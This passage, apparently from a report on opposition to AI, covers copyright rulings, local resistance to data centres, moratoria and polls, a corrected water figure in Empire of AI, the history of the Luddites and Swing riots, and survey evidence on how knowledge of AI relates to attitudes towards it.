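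In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled days apart on whether AI companies may train models on copyrighted books without permission. William Alsup held that Anthropic's training was fair use. He compared the writers' complaint that the model would lead to a flood of competing works to a complaint that schools teach children to write. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, but only because the writers had offered too little evidence of damage to their market. He rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because no child can turn out countless competing books at almost no cost, and he thought that training without permission would often be illegal. The judges disagreed mostly about scale. Whether a practice that is harmless in one reader becomes harmful in a machine serving millions is partly a factual question that sales figures could help settle.

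Anthropic still had to pay because it had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, which Alsup refused to excuse. The company settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. The authors won money over how the company got their books, even though they lost their claim that training wronged them. An illustrator who posted pictures on an open website can't use the piracy argument, however, and may have a worse legal case than a novelist with the same grievance. Some companies now let artists opt out of future training. This gives artists some control, but they have to do the work of opting out, and it doesn't remove what existing models have already learned.

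### Residents: bills, water, noise and pollution

Neighbours of data centres have the most concrete complaints. When Gallup asked opponents of a local data centre for their reasons, half mentioned its use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* also lists pollution, traffic and higher utility bills. Few opponents mentioned concerns about AI itself.

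The effect of data centres on electricity bills depends on how much spare capacity a region has. A large new customer can lower everyone's bills by sharing the fixed cost of the grid, or raise them if the region is short of power stations or the utility charges everybody for new lines. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that US states where demand grew between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price rises. But the independent monitor of PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states, calculated that data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing power capacity for one year. Residents of those states have better grounds for blaming data centres for higher bills than people in regions with power to spare.

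Developers often respond by offering to cover their own costs. In Festus, Missouri, the developer CRG agreed to pay for its energy and any extra infrastructure it needed, according to St. Louis Public Radio (2026). It also promised the city $40 million over ten years, with $3 million a year for the first five years and $5 million a year for the next five. If a utility enforces terms like these, they address much of the complaint about bills, but they don't reduce noise. Flatland, a Kansas City news site, cites a 2026 study that found many data centres often approach or exceed the outdoor noise limit recommended by the US Environmental Protection Agency.

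Pollution is worst where a data centre generates its own power. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines for about a year before the county gave it a permit for 15 of them in July 2025. The company's defenders said that temporary turbines did not need a permit. Even if they were right about the law, people living nearby breathed the exhaust before there was any public review of it.

In a Gallup poll, 55% of supporters of data centres cited jobs. This is one of their weaker arguments, because a finished data centre needs few staff. Kansas exempts developers from some taxes for 20 years if they invest at least $250 million and create 20 jobs. At that minimum, the investment is $12.5 million per job. Tax revenue is a better argument, except where the state has waived it.

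Secrecy makes all these claims harder to check. MPR News' *Lawsuit alleges Hermantown kept public in dark over data center proposal* (2025) describes a suit against the Minnesota city by residents and an environmental group, who allege that its environmental review of "Project Loon" never described the project as a data centre. WBHM's *An Alabama mayor signed an NDA with a data center developer* reports that the Columbiana mayor's non-disclosure agreement became a major sticking point at a crowded town hall. Developers have ordinary reasons for confidentiality, since landowners raise their prices when they hear who is buying. Those reasons are much weaker once officials have to change a law or vote on a permit.

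### The case of Peculiar, Missouri

Peculiar is a town of about 6,000 people some 30 miles from Kansas City. *Peculiar Data Center* (Lewis, 2026), a University of Michigan case study, reports that a large technology company approached the town's leaders about a data centre in 2023. The developer, Diode Ventures, proposed several buildings on about 500 acres beside homes and businesses. Data Center Dynamics valued the project at $1.5 billion. The town changed its zoning code to allow data centres on light industrial land.

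Residents then began to investigate for themselves. Chad Buck, a builder who lived nearby, drove with neighbours to see Google's and Meta's sites in Nebraska and posted pictures of the power lines and substations. An organiser in Indiana, whose town had just successfully opposed a developer, sent 200 spare yard signs. Some residents worried that their homes would lose value, and one who worked on the town's sewers pointed out that its water mains were only six inches wide. Diode said that electrical work for the site would not affect household bills, that its earlier projects had not raised water bills, and that new technology would limit the noise.

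On 15 August 2024 a resident asked about secrecy at a public meeting. The city administrator, Mickey Ary, confirmed that he and the mayor, Doug Stark, had signed non-disclosure agreements with Diode, according to the Press Herald. Nobody told residents which company would use the data centre, and Ary said he didn't know either. Days later the town's elected aldermen halted all data centre applications for 100 days (Bassett, 2024, *Peculiar places 100-day moratorium on data centers*).

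In October the planning commission split 3–3 on whether to remove data centres from the zoning code. On 21 October the aldermen voted unanimously to remove them, which ended the project. In *Peculiar unanimously kills data center*, Bassett described one alderman apologising to the audience. Another alderman, Robert Wells, said that city staff had compared data centres to computer manufacturing and left out their need for water and power.

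The complaint about procedure was strong. Ary himself confirmed the agreements, and the aldermen who had voted for the zoning change said they had not understood it. They had a motive to blame their staff, since the vote had made them unpopular, but they could have defended the project and chose not to. The complaints about harm were much less certain, because the data centre was never built and nobody found out whether the mains could have handled the demand or whether Diode would have kept its promises.

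The mayor called the opponents a "boisterous and ill-informed group" and said they had cost the town, its schools and its fire district what could have been hundreds of millions of dollars. The town did need money; its police worked out of a former video shop. But the mayor had signed a confidentiality agreement, so he was badly placed to complain that residents were ill-informed. In *Peculiar reverses zoning for data center after cries from neighbors*, the television reporter Isabella Ledonne quotes Buck as saying that the residents were "probably not even against data centers, if they're done correctly". If Buck spoke for most of them, an open process might have won the project some support, perhaps on a different site.

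### Moratoria and local votes in late 2026

What Peculiar did in 2024 was unusual at the time but has since become common. Hunter's *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (2026) reports that more than 300 local moratoria were in force across 45 states in early November 2026. Monthly adoptions fell from 73 in June to 28 in September. ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) gives a higher number, but it includes bans as well as pauses, and Hunter's figure covers only moratoria that one university group had reviewed.

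On 3 November voters in eight states approved 33 of 34 local ballot measures to restrict data centres. They rejected all 13 measures that favoured data centres, by an average of about four to one. The 33 victories partly reflect where opponents chose to campaign, but that can't easily explain why all the supporters' measures failed too. Some places have gone beyond a temporary pause. In Monterey Park, California, 88% of voters backed a citywide ban that only another vote can lift, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

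States have been more hesitant. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on large data centres, but the governor vetoed it in April (Rockefeller Institute, 2026). In July New York Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for the largest new data centres for up to a year while officials write rules. President Trump supports faster construction and said in August that communities opposing data centres would "end up being backwards and poor". He has also blamed the opposition on a conspiracy that he says pleases China. But data centres typically need no federal permit, so his support can't override most local decisions.

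Lawsuits can sometimes end a local moratorium on data centres. K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) reports that a Texas county dropped its moratorium after a developer sued in federal court, and MPR News' *Lawsuit filed against city of Eagan over one-year data center moratorium* (2026) reports a similar challenge in Minnesota. Most moratoria also stop very little construction. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* describes a project-by-project audit by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that only 2.3 of about 21 gigawatts of planned data centres in areas with moratoria were likely to be late. The audit left out a statewide pause in Texas, so the real figure may be higher. Even so, SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027. Many towns sensibly adopted a moratorium when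 no project was pending, to gain time to write rules, so 300 moratoria do not amount to 300 cancelled data centres.

### Local polls

Gallup found in March 2026 that 71% of Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Only 53% would oppose a nuclear power plant, and opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001. Gallup called this a "not in my backyard" attitude. More Democrats (56%) than Republicans (39%) were strongly opposed, but 63% of Republicans were opposed overall, as Hampton (2026) notes in *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison*.

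Later polls gave lower numbers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found 61% opposed, and Rasmussen Reports put it at 57% in late November (*57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*). These numbers don't show a decline in opposition, because Annenberg offered a neutral answer, which a quarter of people chose, and its own polls show that opposition had risen 12 points since the spring. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) found the same trend in Pew's surveys, where the share who thought data centres mostly bad for the quality of life nearby rose from 30% to 49% between January and August.

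Many of these people know little about data centres. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) found that few claimed to know a lot about them, so the polls are poor evidence of how much water a data centre uses.

### The water figure in *Empire of AI*

Well-informed critics can get water use wrong too. Google wanted to build a data centre in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people near Santiago, Chile. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao wrote that it could use more than a thousand times as much water as the municipality's population.

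Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, noticed that the figure could not be right. The effective altruism movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and has supported much of the work on AI safety. Masley (2025) divided the town's supposed water use by its population and got about 0.2 litres per person per day, less than people need to drink. He guessed that someone had confused litres with cubic metres (1,000 litres each).

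Hao replied and sent Masley her source, which convinced him that he was right. She investigated with a colleague in Chile and confirmed the error. On 17 December 2025 Hao (2025) published a correction, took full responsibility, and said she had submitted new wording to her publisher. She blamed a government document that gave the figures in litres. Masley had written that the figures she sent him had no units, and that only her request had mentioned litres. Either way, the simple division Masley did would have revealed the mistake.

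| Version | Data centre's water use per year | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao's original | 5.33 billion litres, the most it could draw | Cerrillos, 5.1 million litres | 1,045 times as much |
| Hao's correction | 5.33 billion litres | Cerrillos, 5.1 billion litres | 1.045 times as much |
| Masley's estimate | About 1.4 billion litres | The wider water system, 54.1 billion litres | About 3% |

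With the unit error corrected, the last two rows still differ because Hao uses the maximum in Google's filing. She does so because nobody knows how much a proposed data centre will draw, and companies sometimes ask for more later. Masley bases his estimate on a Google site in Oregon that used about a fifth of a similar maximum. Hao's "could use" is accurate, but a reader may well take it as a forecast. Masley's estimate is probably closer to normal use, though it rests on one comparison in a different climate. He also miscalculated the annual total, writing 1.77 billion litres when his 3.8 million a day comes to about 1.4 billion, but this barely changes his conclusion.

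Hao also corrected the claim that AI might "consume" up to 1.7 trillion gallons of water a year by 2027. The study she cited gave that figure for withdrawal, which includes water that power stations take from a river and put back. Its estimate of water lost to evaporation was about a tenth as large.

The corrections greatly weaken the claim of harm without removing it. It is still fair to worry about a single building that might draw as much water as a whole municipality, nine years into a drought. Hao's complaint about procedure never depended on the ratio. Local activists had found Google's figure deep in a 347-page filing, and she described the approval process as largely a rubber stamp. Masley later praised her openness, and both acted as good-faith critics should. But the original number was in a popular book for months, and some people who repeated it will never see the correction.

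### What joins these critics to safety-motivated ones, and what divides them

It is a little surprising that the correction came from someone in effective altruism, since both sides distrust the AI companies. Both also object to a few firms making decisions for people who never agreed to them, and want outsiders to be able to check what the firms say. Workers who fear replacement and safety-motivated critics both expect AI to become very capable. Residents' complaints about noise don't depend on that expectation, because a data centre is equally loud however capable its models are.

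Some critics of present harms think talk of extinction hurts their cause. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, argue that it distracts people from real damage and helps companies, since a product that might end civilisation sounds powerful and valuable. The second claim is plausible for an executive who is raising money, but it fits badly with researchers who resign and ask governments to stop the work. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, and found that reading about existential risk did not make people less worried about immediate harms. The two causes may still compete for the attention of legislators and journalists, whose time is limited.

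The critics are more deeply divided over remedies. A company could satisfy most of Peculiar's residents by building the same data centre in an empty desert with its own power supply, but that would do nothing for safety-motivated critics. PauseAI would leave narrow systems alone, including the image generators that illustrators object to. If engineers learned to control a superintelligence perfectly, that would answer the safety-motivated critics' main fear, but illustrators might still be out of work.

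## What it means to be against technology, from the Luddites to today

The label "anti-technology" covers at least four different positions. Opponents may apply it to an illustrator who wants payment, town residents who want quiet and a researcher who wants a treaty, though these people have little in common.

### Four positions under one label

Facial recognition illustrates the different ways people oppose technology. Someone may oppose one use of it, such as police scanning the faces in a crowd, and still unlock a phone with similar software. Someone else may oppose only the terms on which an employer introduces it. For example, a courier might accept selfie checks if a person reviewed every failed check and the courier could appeal. Other people want nobody to build facial recognition at all, though they accept other technologies, such as vaccines and dishwashers. A few oppose the entire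 technological system, the network of modern machines and the industries that depend on them, and would probably regard a ban on facial recognition as a distraction.

The Hollywood screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 were mostly contesting the terms on which AI would be used. They bargained for the right to use it with a studio's consent, which they probably wouldn't have done if they rejected the technology itself.

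Someone can use a chatbot every day and support a ban on superintelligence without being a hypocrite, because the ban is on a different technology, one that does not exist yet. In the same way, someone can drive to work and support a ban on leaded petrol. The charge of hypocrisy is stronger if the ban would also take away the chatbot, as PauseAI's limits on training might, and a supporter of those limits should be willing to give the chatbot up.

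The label does fit a follower of Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician who killed three people with bombs in a campaign against modern technology. It fits even if the follower writes on a laptop, because he can say the system has left him no practical alternative.

People can also ask for less than they want. Someone who hopes to abolish facial recognition may campaign only for couriers to have a right of appeal. Even if that is a reason to doubt the campaigner's candour, it is not a reason to deny couriers the right.

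### What the Luddites did

The Luddites' first recorded protest took place in February and early March 1811 in Arnold, a village near Nottingham. Framework knitters entered workshops and removed wires from the stocking frames without breaking the machines. They left the wires in churches as "hostages" for their employers' good behaviour, as Griffin describes in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*. The knitters wanted fair rates, wages in cash instead of goods, and jobs reserved for men who had served an apprenticeship. They also objected to wide frames, which employers used to make cheaper, poorer stockings.

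The employers did not give way, and on the night of 11 March knitters destroyed about 60 frames in Arnold. Higher piece rates calmed the district for a while, but trade worsened and the attacks resumed in autumn. On 10 November a group broke into the house of a hosier named Hollingworth. One attacker was shot dead. The others smashed the furniture and every wide frame but left the standard frames alone.

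Luddites were later less selective, and broke some standard frames because employers paid reduced wages for work on them or had women operate them. The knitters were partly defending men's hold on skilled work, so women who earned their living at a frame had reason to fear the Luddites.

The Luddites took their name from Ned Ludd, a probably legendary worker said to have smashed frames in 1779. A proclamation in his name threatened informers with death (The National Archives, *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*). But Luddites also wrote petitions and organised public protests. They had few lawful ways to bargain because Parliament had banned trade unions in 1799 (Macmillan, *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*). In one song, they looked forward to a time when custom and law would secure "full fashioned work at the old fashioned price".

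The knitters took the law seriously. Binfield (2004), in *Luddites and Luddism*, shows that they justified their attacks by citing a royal charter of 1663, which let their trade regulate itself. In a declaration of January 1812, they claimed that the charter could override an Act of Parliament. They were wrong about that, but the charter still had some legal force, and their company had used it to win a court case as recently as 1808.

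The movement reached Yorkshire and Lancashire early in 1812 and changed as it spread.

| Region | Who took part | Main targets | What they wanted | Closest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nottinghamshire, Derbyshire, Leicestershire | Framework knitters | Wide stocking frames, and some standard ones | Better rates, cash wages, apprenticed labour | Against the terms |
| West Riding of Yorkshire | Croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth by hand | Shearing frames | An end to the machines that did their job | Against one technology |
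| Lancashire and Cheshire | Weavers, spinners, coal miners | Power looms | Work and wages, cheaper food, political reform | Mixed |

In Yorkshire, about 300 people attacked a mill at Horbury on 9 April. Three days later, soldiers and Luddites exchanged fire at William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, and two Luddites died. A group of croppers then murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall.

The government had already responded with force. In March 1812 Parliament raised the maximum penalty for breaking stocking or lace frames from fourteen years' transportation to death. Lord Byron spoke against the measure in the House of Lords. The state deployed 12,000 troops, more than Wellington took to fight Napoleon's armies in the Iberian Peninsula in 1808, according to *The machine breakers* (Hobsbawm, 1952). In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged three men for Horsfall's murder. A week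 later they hanged fourteen more for the attack on Cartwright's mill and related activities, according to The Victorian Web.

### How historians have interpreted them

Hobsbawm wrote his essay against historians who treated machine-breaking as blind rage. He called much of it "collective bargaining by riot" and explained why it made sense as a tactic. The knitters worked in scattered villages, often on frames rented from their employers, so a strike was hard to organise and harder to enforce. Breaking the frames ensured that nobody else could do the work. It was also an old method, which miners had used against pit machinery they had no wish to abolish.

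A separate kind of wrecking did express hostility to new machines, but Hobsbawm thought it was rarer and more selective than people assumed. In 1778–80, Lancashire rioters spared spinning machines with 24 spindles or fewer, which a family could use at home, and destroyed larger ones, which suited only factories.

Hobsbawm overstated his case when he wrote that the Midlands Luddites of 1811–12 did not target new machinery at all. The men at Hollingworth's house broke the wide frames and spared the others. Bargaining also does not fully describe what the Yorkshire croppers were doing, because for them the machine itself was the threat.

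In *The Making of the English Working Class*, Thompson (1963) put more weight on politics. Older laws had limited who could enter a trade and which machines employers could use, and workers had petitioned Parliament to enforce them. Parliament repealed such protections for the woollen trades in 1809. Lord Liverpool, who became prime minister in 1812, said the legislature should "leave everything to find its own level". Thompson saw Luddism as a crisis in this change from regulation to the free market. On that reading, the Luddites were defending rules that employers and Parliament had abandoned.

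Thompson wanted to rescue these workers from "the enormous condescension of posterity", but he allowed that their hostility to industry may have been backward-looking and their conspiracies foolhardy. He also took seriously the possibility that some of them planned a revolution. Malcolm Thomis, in *The Luddites* (1970), saw local disputes, mainly about wages, with little contact between regions. A letter seized by a magistrate's spy suggests some contact between Nottingham and Huddersfield, but one letter can't establish a national conspiracy.

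In *Blood in the Machine* (2023), the journalist Brian Merchant compares the mill owners to technology founders who use software to get around labour laws and customs, and the Luddites to today's warehouse workers and drivers. The comparison works well for disputes over the terms on which technology is used, but it is much less useful for understanding objections to data centre noise or superintelligence. Anyone who treats the Luddites as heroes also has to account for Horsfall's murder.

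All these historians reject the popular picture of the Luddites as people who smashed machines for being new. They disagree about whether the Luddites were mainly bargaining, defending a social order or trying to overthrow one, and their main aim probably varied by region.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The riots of 1830 offer better statistical evidence on whether machines caused unrest. Farm labourers across southern and eastern England burned barns, demanded higher wages and broke threshing machines in the name of a fictitious Captain Swing. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, provided up to half of a labourer's winter income when done by hand. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive.

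In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) matched mentions of threshing machines in newspaper advertisements and farming surveys with records of the riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6% of parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% of those with at least one.

This comparison could mislead, since farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, or something else about a parish may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked at soil, which neither farmers nor rioters could change. The early machines were profitable only for threshing wheat, which was harder to grow on heavy clay, so parishes with more clay had fewer machines. Those parishes also had fewer riots in 1830–32, whereas clay had made no clear difference to unrest before then.

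This method implies that each additional machine caused more than six riots, while the simple comparison gives about 0.4. Caprettini and Voth attribute much of the gap to patchy records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but the advertisements mention machines in only 36 of them. The soil may also have affected unrest in ways that Caprettini and Voth could not measure. Their evidence that the machines contributed to the riots is strong, but their estimate of more than six riots per machine is less reliable.

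The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where a labourer could look for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons on which poor families had kept animals. These further results are more tentative, but a loss of income explains them better than a dislike of novelty does. Griffin adds that in many places farmers had used threshing machines for decades before anyone attacked them. Voth told the American Economic Association that societies should adopt productive machines and use welfare systems so that people "don't lose out too much".

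### Neo-Luddites and the politics of machines

In 1990 the American psychologist Chellis Glendinning tried to reclaim the insult "Luddite" in "Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto". She wrote that neo-Luddites opposed technologies that damage people and communities, but not technology itself, since making tools is part of human culture. She argued that technologies are political because they favour certain interests, and that people should judge them by their effects on society as well as their convenience to the user. On this view, someone who loves a car should also consider what roads have done to the town.

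Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, had given this view its best-known defence in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980). One of his examples is a mechanical tomato harvester, developed by University of California researchers, that was so expensive it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s some 32,000 jobs had been lost. Winner argued that publicly funded research had repeatedly favoured large farms, though he did not allege a plot, and that calling the result "progress" hid the choice.

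He also argued that some technologies need a particular kind of authority. A society with nuclear weapons has to guard them through a strict chain of command, however democratic it is in other respects. Critics of AI argue similarly that systems only a few companies can afford to build will concentrate power. Their argument is weaker where smaller firms can build and run their own useful models.

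Winner's reasoning supports public scrutiny of a machine before people come to depend on it. Glendinning went much further, wanting to dismantle nuclear, chemical, electromagnetic and computer technologies, along with genetic engineering and television. This would mean losing hospital scanners as well as missiles. She favoured solar and wind power, but the chemical and electrical industries make the equipment for both. She denied being anti-technology and hoped that people would invent better tools, but a programme that broad is anti-technology in the ordinary sense.

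### Revolution against the technological system

Kaczynski did not think that people could choose the good tools and reject the rest. In *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), he argued roughly as follows:

1. Modern technologies depend on one another. Advanced medicine, for example, needs chemistry, computing and a rich industrial economy.
2. Each new technology looks attractive by itself, but together they reduce freedom. The car began as an option, then cities spread out until many people could not manage without one.
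3. The system needs people to behave in ways that keep it running, so it will keep adapting them to its needs.
4. Reform can only delay this, which leaves revolution against technology itself as the only remedy.

Kaczynski's bombings, carried out between 1978 and 1995, also injured 23 people. His crimes don't refute his argument, but it has serious faults. The second step describes a real problem, since it is hard to live without a smartphone, for example, but the fourth step doesn't follow from it. Governments have removed lead from petrol and phased out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer without abandoning cars or refrigerators. Kaczynski could correctly reply that these reforms left the system intact, but they show that people can reject one part of it and keep others. Workers have also won shorter hours and safer factories within industrial society. Kaczynski accepted that a sudden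 collapse would kill many people, because the world could not feed its population without advanced technology.

Anti-Tech Resistance, a group founded in France in 2022, takes much of its theory from Kaczynski's books. It wants to bring down the technologies developed since the first industrial revolution and return to pre-industrial ones. It describes itself as an above-ground movement, and its known activities include talks, protests and blockades. In November 2024 its members blockaded a cybersecurity conference in Rennes because the conference supported military and civilian AI. Security agencies that write about "anti-technology extremism" need to distinguish people who share Kaczynski's diagnosis from people who also share his methods.

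Critics who are all called anti-technology can still disagree with each other, as Anti-Tech Resistance's quarrels show. When governments met in Paris for an AI summit in February 2025, the group held a counter-summit. It also disrupted another counter-summit, organised by the writer Éric Sadin, because he had invited the mayor of Paris, whom the group considered a supporter of AI. French environmental and left-wing groups have called Anti-Tech Resistance reactionary. Anti-Tech Resistance would also be unlikely to support the international inspectors that PauseAI wants, because they would need advanced technology to do their work.

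### Were past resisters wrong?

People who call AI's critics Luddites usually mean that earlier generations resisted machines that nearly everyone now values, so today's critics are probably wrong too.

If many past alarms about technology were exaggerated or self-interested, it is reasonable to examine a new one with some suspicion. The best evidence for this argument is in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), by Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of innovation at Harvard. The book describes resistance to coffee, margarine, refrigeration, recorded music and genetically modified crops, among other things. Established industries often presented a threat to their income as a threat to the public. American dairy producers, for example, campaigned for taxes on margarine and for laws against colouring it yellow.

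Resistance can also do harm. In a 2017 working paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth reported that areas affected by the Swing riots adopted technology and filed patents more slowly for decades. They left this result out of their published article, so it deserves some caution. In 2002, during a severe food shortage, Zambia's government refused American maize because it might be genetically modified.

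The economic case for machines is old. William Cobbett, a radical journalist who sympathised with poor workers, told the Luddites in 1816 that employers would spend what they saved on wages elsewhere, which would create other work. Over the following century, British workers became much richer, and machines did not cause permanent mass unemployment.

Cobbett had turned against threshing machines by 1831, because labourers who could have been threshing were doing useless work on half-empty stomachs. Workers who lost their trades often did not gain from the new wealth. In 1826, half of Bolton's 6,000 handloom weavers had no work or only half their usual work. The historian Robert Skidelsky, writing for Project Syndicate (2014), judged the Luddites "wrong on many points" but credited the most thoughtful of them with seeing that lower wages also destroy businesses, because workers have less to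 spend.

The gains took a long time to reach workers in general, so the Luddites could have been right about their own prospects even if they were wrong about Britain's. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated in 2009 that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages then grew faster than output per worker until 1900. Other historians find a shorter lag, but on Allen's figures a cropper aged 20 in 1812 would have been 48 before wages began to catch up. The economist Aleksandar Tomic said of the industrial changes of the late nineteenth century that "it took us about 50 years to figure it out, and two world wars" (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*).

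The record of past resistance is also selective. People remember the Luddites because the machines they fought were adopted anyway, and seldom call critics Luddites when events proved them right. In the 1920s the physician Alice Hamilton warned that lead in petrol would poison the public. Companies sold leaded petrol anyway, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021. A fair test of the argument would include critics who were right, such as Hamilton, as well as the opponents of margarine.

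Resistance has sometimes improved a technology without stopping it. In 1889 an electrical lineman died in public view among the wires above a Manhattan street. The outcry helped the city force companies to bury their overhead lines, and New York continued to use electricity. Thomas Edison had encouraged public fear of high-voltage current, partly because his rivals sold it, but the wires were dangerous whatever his motives.

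Cars followed a similar course. Ralph Nader attacked their design in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), and Congress passed a safety law the next year. Deaths per mile driven in the United States have since fallen by roughly three quarters, though better roads and medical care account for part of that, and the rate was already falling before Nader wrote. Nader opposed the terms on which companies sold cars but did not want to abolish cars, so "anti-technology" would describe him poorly too.

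Juma thought that people mostly fear loss rather than novelty, and that governments should involve the public early and help those who stand to lose. His history therefore supports answering critics more than it supports dismissing them.

The history of the Luddites is more relevant to AI's effect on work than to the risk of extinction. Earlier economies eventually created new jobs, which is some evidence against predictions that AI will end employment, although a machine that could do nearly all intellectual work might be different. The failure of many past prophecies of doom is a reason to distrust anyone certain that AI will kill everyone. But the Luddites never claimed that a shearing frame might escape its owner's control, so their defeat is very weak evidence about whether a superintelligent system could.

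## Who is entitled to criticise: the public's knowledge and the insider's loyalty

Supporters of AI companies often dismiss outside critics for not understanding the technology and inside critics for being disloyal. Either complaint can be fair in a particular case, but together they leave almost nobody entitled to criticise, because the people who know most about a frontier lab's models usually work there.

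### The deficit model

Researchers who study public attitudes to science use the term "deficit model" for the view that people resist a technology out of ignorance, superstition or fear, and would mostly accept it if they understood the science. If the model is right, people who know more about the science should be more favourable to the technology.

Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, tested this with the raw data from 193 national surveys in 40 countries, nearly all from 1989 to 2004. Respondents answered factual questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria, and gave their opinions about science in general or about particular fields such as nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) food. For each survey, Allum and colleagues estimated how well scores on the factual questions predicted opinions after allowing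 for age, sex and education, which gave them 499 estimates to combine.

The average effect was 0.08, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. At that strength, someone who beat 84% of people on the quiz would typically be more favourable than about 53% of them. The link between general knowledge and opinions of science as a whole was stronger, at 0.14. General knowledge had close to no link with opinions of GM food, and a slightly negative link with opinions of environmental science. Knowledge of biology predicted opinions of GM food a little better, at about 0.07.

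The deficit model contains a little truth. People who know more about science tend to view it slightly more favourably, and *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found this link in all but one of 144 countries. But the link doesn't show that teaching people science would change their minds, because people who already like science may learn more of it. Allum and colleagues deliberately made no claim about causes.

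Britain tried something closer to teaching in 2003, during an official public debate on GM crops called "GM Nation?". The organisers recruited 77 members of the public, who met twice and spent the two weeks in between looking into the subject. By the second meeting, they were more willing to believe that GM crops might help medicine and poor countries, but their worries about the risks had hardened. Without a comparison group, the result is only suggestive, but it gives some reason to doubt that informing people removes their opposition.

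### Knowledge of AI

None of those surveys asked about AI. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports that people who knew less about AI tended to be more willing to use it. In four polls that Tully and colleagues ran, between 64% and 74% of people predicted the opposite, and all 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

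The results were the opposite. In most of the studies, participants took a test of 17 or 25 questions about AI, then described how they used AI or would like to use it. The correlations below are converted from the test statistics that Tully and colleagues published.

| Who took part | What the researchers measured | Change with more knowledge | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 countries | Agreement with four positive statements about AI products | About 6 percentage points lower for each doubling of a country's AI skills score | −0.60 |
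| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for assignments, from 1 to 5 | −0.05 per correct answer | −0.23 |
| 401 people online | Use of AI tools in the past six months, from 1 to 5 | −0.09 per correct answer | −0.28 |
| 1,006 Americans, matched to the population | Preference for AI over a human in five tasks, from 1 to 7 | −0.10 per correct answer | −0.32 |
| 1,000 people online | Agreement with the four positive statements, from 1 to 7 | −0.04 per correct answer | −0.07 |
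| 1,099 people online | Preference for AI over a human in 26 tasks, from 1 to 7 | −0.05 per correct answer | −0.19 |

The comparison of countries has the largest correlation but is the weakest evidence, because countries with many AI specialists also differ from others in many other ways. The effects among individuals are modest, though most are larger than the average effect Allum and colleagues found for science.

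Tully and colleagues think awe explains this. A program that writes a love poem seems more magical to people who don't know that it predicts words from patterns in its training data. In a seventh study, people who knew less about AI were keener on it for tasks that seem to need human traits, such as a sense of humour, while people who knew more were keener on it for tasks that mostly need logic or calculation.

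This evidence counts strongly against the idea that education will win customers for AI, but much less against the deficit model's claim that ignorance feeds fear of it. Willingness to use AI is different from approval of the companies that make it, and many people use a chatbot at work while wishing that governments would restrain its maker. In the study of 1,000 people, those who knew less were also more afraid of what AI might do to humanity, as the deficit model predicts, although the correlation was only about −0.11.

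Many complaints also have little to do with what a quiz about algorithms tests. Someone who lives beside a data centre and objects to the noise needs to know how loud its generators are and what the permit allows, so "You don't understand AI" is a poor reply. Ignorance matters when it makes the claim itself wrong, as it did with the faulty water figure in *Empire of AI*, and then a critic can fairly expect to be corrected.

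### What experts think, and what the public thinks

Experts see AI very differently from the public. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, conducted between August and October 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives further figures on the economy and medical care, but they come from the same Pew surveys, so they don't confirm the gap independently.

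| Opinion | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will be good for how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will be good for the economy | 69% | 21% |
| AI will be good for medical care | 84% | 44% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| I am highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
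| I worry more that regulation will be too weak than too strict | 56% | About 60% |
| I have little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

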